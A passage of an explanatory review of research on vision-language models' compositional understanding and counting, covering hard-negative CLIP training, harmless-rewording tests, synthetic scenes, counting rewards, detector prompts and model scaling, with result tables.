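Comparing the sizes of two objects remained the hardest task. Some of the gain on count may again reflect the objects' size rather than their number, because the training pictures come from the same pipeline.

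Existence improved by 25 points in one direction and by two in the other. Invented similarities show how this can happen:

| Image | "There is a giraffe" | "There is no giraffe" |
|---|---|---|
| With a giraffe | 30 | 28 |
| Without a giraffe | 22 | 25 |

Each image has a higher similarity score with its own caption than with the other caption, so image-to-text accuracy is 100%. But both captions mention a giraffe, and both score higher with the image that contains one. Text-to-image accuracy is therefore 50%, and a search for images without giraffes would still return images with them.

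### What the retraining cost, and how far it carried over

With L_hn alone, CLIP reached 64.3% and 60.8% on SPEC, roughly ten points more than with both losses. But its average on nine general classification and retrieval datasets fell to 62.4%, from 67.5% for the original CLIP. With both losses the average was 68.7%, which Peng and colleagues count as a small improvement over the original. Training on the web pairs alone gave 69.4%, though, so adding the hard negatives lowered the average by 0.7 points.

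They tested the model on ARO and on EqBen, a benchmark of small changes to pictures, to find out whether it had merely adapted to SPEC. They also tested a version of CLIP that was trained further without hard negatives.

| Model | ARO attributes | ARO relations | ARO word order | EqBen group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.2% | 63.9% | 53.3% | 10.1% |
| Further training, no hard negatives | 65.1% | 68.0% | 54.1% | 11.1% |
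| Further training with hard negatives | 66.4% | 73.7% | 60.7% | 11.7% |

The gains over the version without hard negatives are 1.3 to 6.6 points on ARO and 0.6 on EqBen. The EqBen result is still below the 16.7% expected from random similarities. ARO's foils are often odd enough to spot without the picture, so part of the ARO gain may come from CLIP getting better at recognizing which captions sound normal. Most of what CLIP learned from SPEC's pipeline therefore did not transfer to other kinds of pictures and captions.

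### Harmless rewordings

A model trained on altered captions might learn to reject any alteration, even one that keeps the meaning. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tests this by taking items from existing benchmarks and adding a third caption that means the same as the correct one. For "cutting board next to pan", the incorrect caption is "cutting board far from pan" and the added one is "cutting board near pan". In other items, the added caption changes only the order, as when "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". The set has 27,443 items with a replaced word or phrase and 28,748 with a changed order.

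In the stricter test, both correct captions must score higher than the foil. The last column shows how often a model ranked the foil between the two correct captions, which means it treated the rewording as a change of meaning. NegCLIP, SVLC and DAC-LLM are earlier versions of CLIP trained with hard negatives. All the figures are for replaced words.

| Model | Original beats foil | Both correct captions beat foil | Foil in between |
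|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| New model, foils only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| New model, foils and rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise the drop between the first two columns. Random guessing also drops by 16.7 points, so the drops of 14.9 points for CLIP and 16.6 points for NegCLIP are not signs of damage. DAC-LLM's drop of 38.7 points does indicate damage. It scored 26 points higher than CLIP on the usual test but only two points higher on the stricter one.

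Hard-negative training still usually helped, though less than the standard benchmarks suggested. Across both kinds of rewording, 11 of the seven earlier models' 14 results on the stricter test are higher than CLIP's.

The likely cause is the training data. Every altered caption these models were trained on was wrong, so they could lower the loss by detecting alterations without learning which ones make a caption wrong. DAC-LLM's average similarity was 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the foils and 0.131 for the harmless rewordings.

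Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on 591,753 captions, each paired with one foil and one rewording that kept the meaning. On replaced words, the new model beat all seven earlier models in the stricter test, but it scored only 2.3 points higher than a model trained with foils alone and far below people. The benefit was also narrow, since a model trained only on reordered captions did worse on replaced words than one trained on both reordered captions and captions with replaced words.

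SPEC's method avoids the simplest version of this shortcut. "The sheep is small in the image" is wrong for one picture in a set and right for another, so the model can't reject it from the wording alone. But Peng and colleagues didn't test other phrasings, so it's unknown whether their model would accept "tiny" for "small".

Later methods address parts of the problem. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) joins two images and their captions, swaps a word between the captions to make a foil, and also trains on several correct captions. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) uses 2.07 million foils from a language model prompted to change the meaning significantly. This instruction keeps harmless rewordings from being counted as wrong, but doesn't by itself teach a model to accept them.

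Dual encoders still struggle to detect a change to a single word in a caption. *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) tested three CLIP-based models on choosing between a long, correct caption and a copy with one word replaced. They chose the correct caption 62.1%, 54.0% and 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Synthetic scenes for generative models

Generative models can also train on computer-made pictures. Peinl, Tischler and colleagues (2026), in *SITUATE*, rendered rooms with up to 15 cubes, spheres, cones and cylinders on and around a table. The questions ask for objects of a given shape, colour or place, and some ask about things that aren't there. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 23,000 questions, in four versions:

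- **Short answers:** the model learns to state the number.
- **Long answers:** it learns to count the objects in each place and add them up.
- **Photographs:** it trains on a similar number of questions from PixMo-Count.
- **Mixed:** it trains on a blend of photographs and long answers, of about the same total size.

| Test | Before | Short answers | Long answers | Photographs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
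| SITUATE | 36.3% | 29.5% | 50.3% | 27.3% | 52.7% |
| PixMo-Count | 51.8% | 54.4% | 35.6% | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| CountBench | 81.9% | 67.4% | 47.1% | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| TallyQA, harder items | 25.5% | 24.3% | 21.7% | 28.7% | 27.5% |
| Average | 48.9% | 43.9% | 38.5% | 51.0% | 55.5% |

Peinl and colleagues conclude that their scenes help a model generalise, because training on them with short answers raised its PixMo-Count score by 2.6 points, while training on photographs lowered its SITUATE score. But the 2.6-point rise is within the margin of error for 527 questions, and the same training lowered the model's CountBench score by 14.5 points.

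The mixed version has the best average, but its lead comes from SITUATE's own test. On the other three tests it averages 56.5%, compared with 58.8% for the version trained on photographs alone and 53.1% for the model before training. Replacing some of the photographs with rendered scenes made the model better at handling rendered scenes but slightly lowered its average on the other tests.

The model trained only on long answers learned to count by adding groups together, even when the picture didn't call for it. When asked to count blue cubes, it sometimes invented blue cones as another group to add. But it did better than the other single-source versions on SITUATE's larger counts, so Peinl and colleagues suggest short answers for counts up to four and long answers for higher counts.

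### Rewarding correct counts

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a given answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Counting suits this method because a program can check a number.

*Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026) presents CountDrawBench, a benchmark of 1,574 questions about floor plans, circuit diagrams, mechanical drawings and molecules, such as how many diodes a circuit contains. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 59.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 54.1%.

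They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 7,000 other questions, with eight answers to each. If N is the model's count and N* the true one, the reward for the number is

1 if N = N*, otherwise ½ · max(0, 1 − |N − N*| / max(N*, 1))

A model can earn the full reward even if it misses one door and counts a window instead. Li and colleagues therefore added two more rewards. For the first, used where the training data includes the objects' positions, the model also draws a box around each object it counts, and the program measures how well these boxes overlap the true ones. For the second, the model counts again in each quarter of the picture, and the program compares the sum with the model's first answer.

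| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Exact match | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 3.37 |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 46.4% | 3.02 |
| Reward for the number only | 49.1% | 3.09 |
| Number and boxes | 50.3% | 2.80 |
| Number and recount | 52.4% | 3.03 |
| All three rewards | 54.3% | 2.80 |

Rewarding the right number brought answers a little closer to the correct number but did not make more of them exactly right. The full method did produce more exact answers, but only on some drawings. On the 722 questions with known positions, correct answers rose from 203 to 283, and nearly all of that gain came from one collection of computer-generated plans and circuits. These 722 questions account for the entire improvement, because the model's score rose by about one point on mechanical drawings and fell by almost three on molecules.

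The training made correct counts more trustworthy. Among correct answers on those 722 questions, the share with boxes that matched the true objects poorly fell from 76% to 25%, compared with 46% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This fits the earlier finding that models that point accurately before counting can use their marks.

The improvement that carried over was mostly in estimation. On FSC-147's photographs, exact match rose only from 15.0% to 16.8%, but mean absolute error fell from 27.1 to 19.5. On aerial pictures of parked cars, mean absolute error fell from 19.5 to 12.0.

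### Borrowing a detector

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds information to the prompt. *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran an object detector on each photograph and listed its findings in the prompt, with lines such as "bowl 1 lower-left: 0.95", where the last number is the detector's confidence. The questions are yes/no, such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?", so guessing would score 50%.

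| Model | Alone | With the detector's list |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 74.9% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 62.5% |
| Detector alone | 72.8% | – |

The detector by itself beat three of the five models. But four models scored higher with the list than the detector did alone, so they must have contributed information beyond the list, perhaps by detecting objects it had missed. Chen and colleagues describe InternVL3.5 as incompatible with the method. That seems too strong, since the model scored about three points above its unaided result when the list left out the confidence numbers.

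How much the detector's list helps depends on its accuracy. When the list included less certain detections, Ovis2.5-2B lost 15 points and scored well below its unaided result, because it accepted listed objects that weren't there. Merging the detector's internal features with the model's own and retraining reached 78.0% at best, less than the plain list. All five models are small, and stronger ones may have less to gain.

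### Larger and newer models

For the models of 2024, the evidence suggested that increasing model size would not solve the problem without special methods. *UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 60 models on more than 50 benchmarks. More data and parameters improved object recognition but did little for relations and reasoning, where better data and training objectives mattered more. Kamath and colleagues likewise found that no larger version of CLIP did much better on foils and rewordings. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) links the limit to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving obvious facts out of captions.

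Newer generative models are clearly better, with near-perfect scores on What'sUp in 2026. It's harder to say how much of the improvement is due to size. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 79.2% on SITUATE and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.3%, but the two differ in generation as well as size. Molmo-7B, which was trained on PixMo-Count, scored 87.1% on it, 12 points more than Qwen3-VL-32B. On technical drawings, the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 51.2%, less than the nine-billion-parameter Qwen scored after reinforcement learning.

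Comparing models within one family isolates the effect of model size better. In October 2026, researchers tested Qwen3.5 models on 13 tasks about three-dimensional objects made of coloured blocks. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.8 billion to 27 billion raised scores by 18 to 42 points on six tasks, including counting the different colours in an object. Scores on the other seven changed by at most 6.4 points. One of those seven tasks is to count the blocks of each colour, and the largest of these models got all the numbers right for only 3.0% of objects, compared with 93.3% for people.

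Reasoning also improved scores unevenly. Across 12 open models, it raised average accuracy from 27.1% to 41.0% on the number of colours, but only from 0.7% to 1.0% on the full list of counts.

### Learning a count without using it

The same researchers then fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 800 more objects, leaving its vision encoder unchanged. The model's accuracy on the full list of counts rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. The test objects came from the same generator as the training objects, so the result doesn't show that the model can count blocks in other kinds of pictures.

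The researchers asked the fine-tuned model which colour of block was most common, first with the pictures and then with only its own earlier counts as text. Knowing how many blocks there are of each colour is enough to answer this question.

| Objects | Answering from the pictures | Answering from its own counts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.0% | 74.2% |
| Those it had counted perfectly | 40.8% | 99.4% |

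The model could almost always work out the answer from a list of numbers, and it could produce the right list for most objects. But when shown the pictures and asked which colour was most common, it didn't combine the two steps. The training had taught it to answer one question, and it couldn't use the counts to answer another.

Models without this training were inconsistent too. Across the 12 open models, the colours they named as most common matched their own counts for 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% by chance. The models answered without reasoning first, so having them write down their counts before answering might remove much of the inconsistency, but this would help only models that count correctly.
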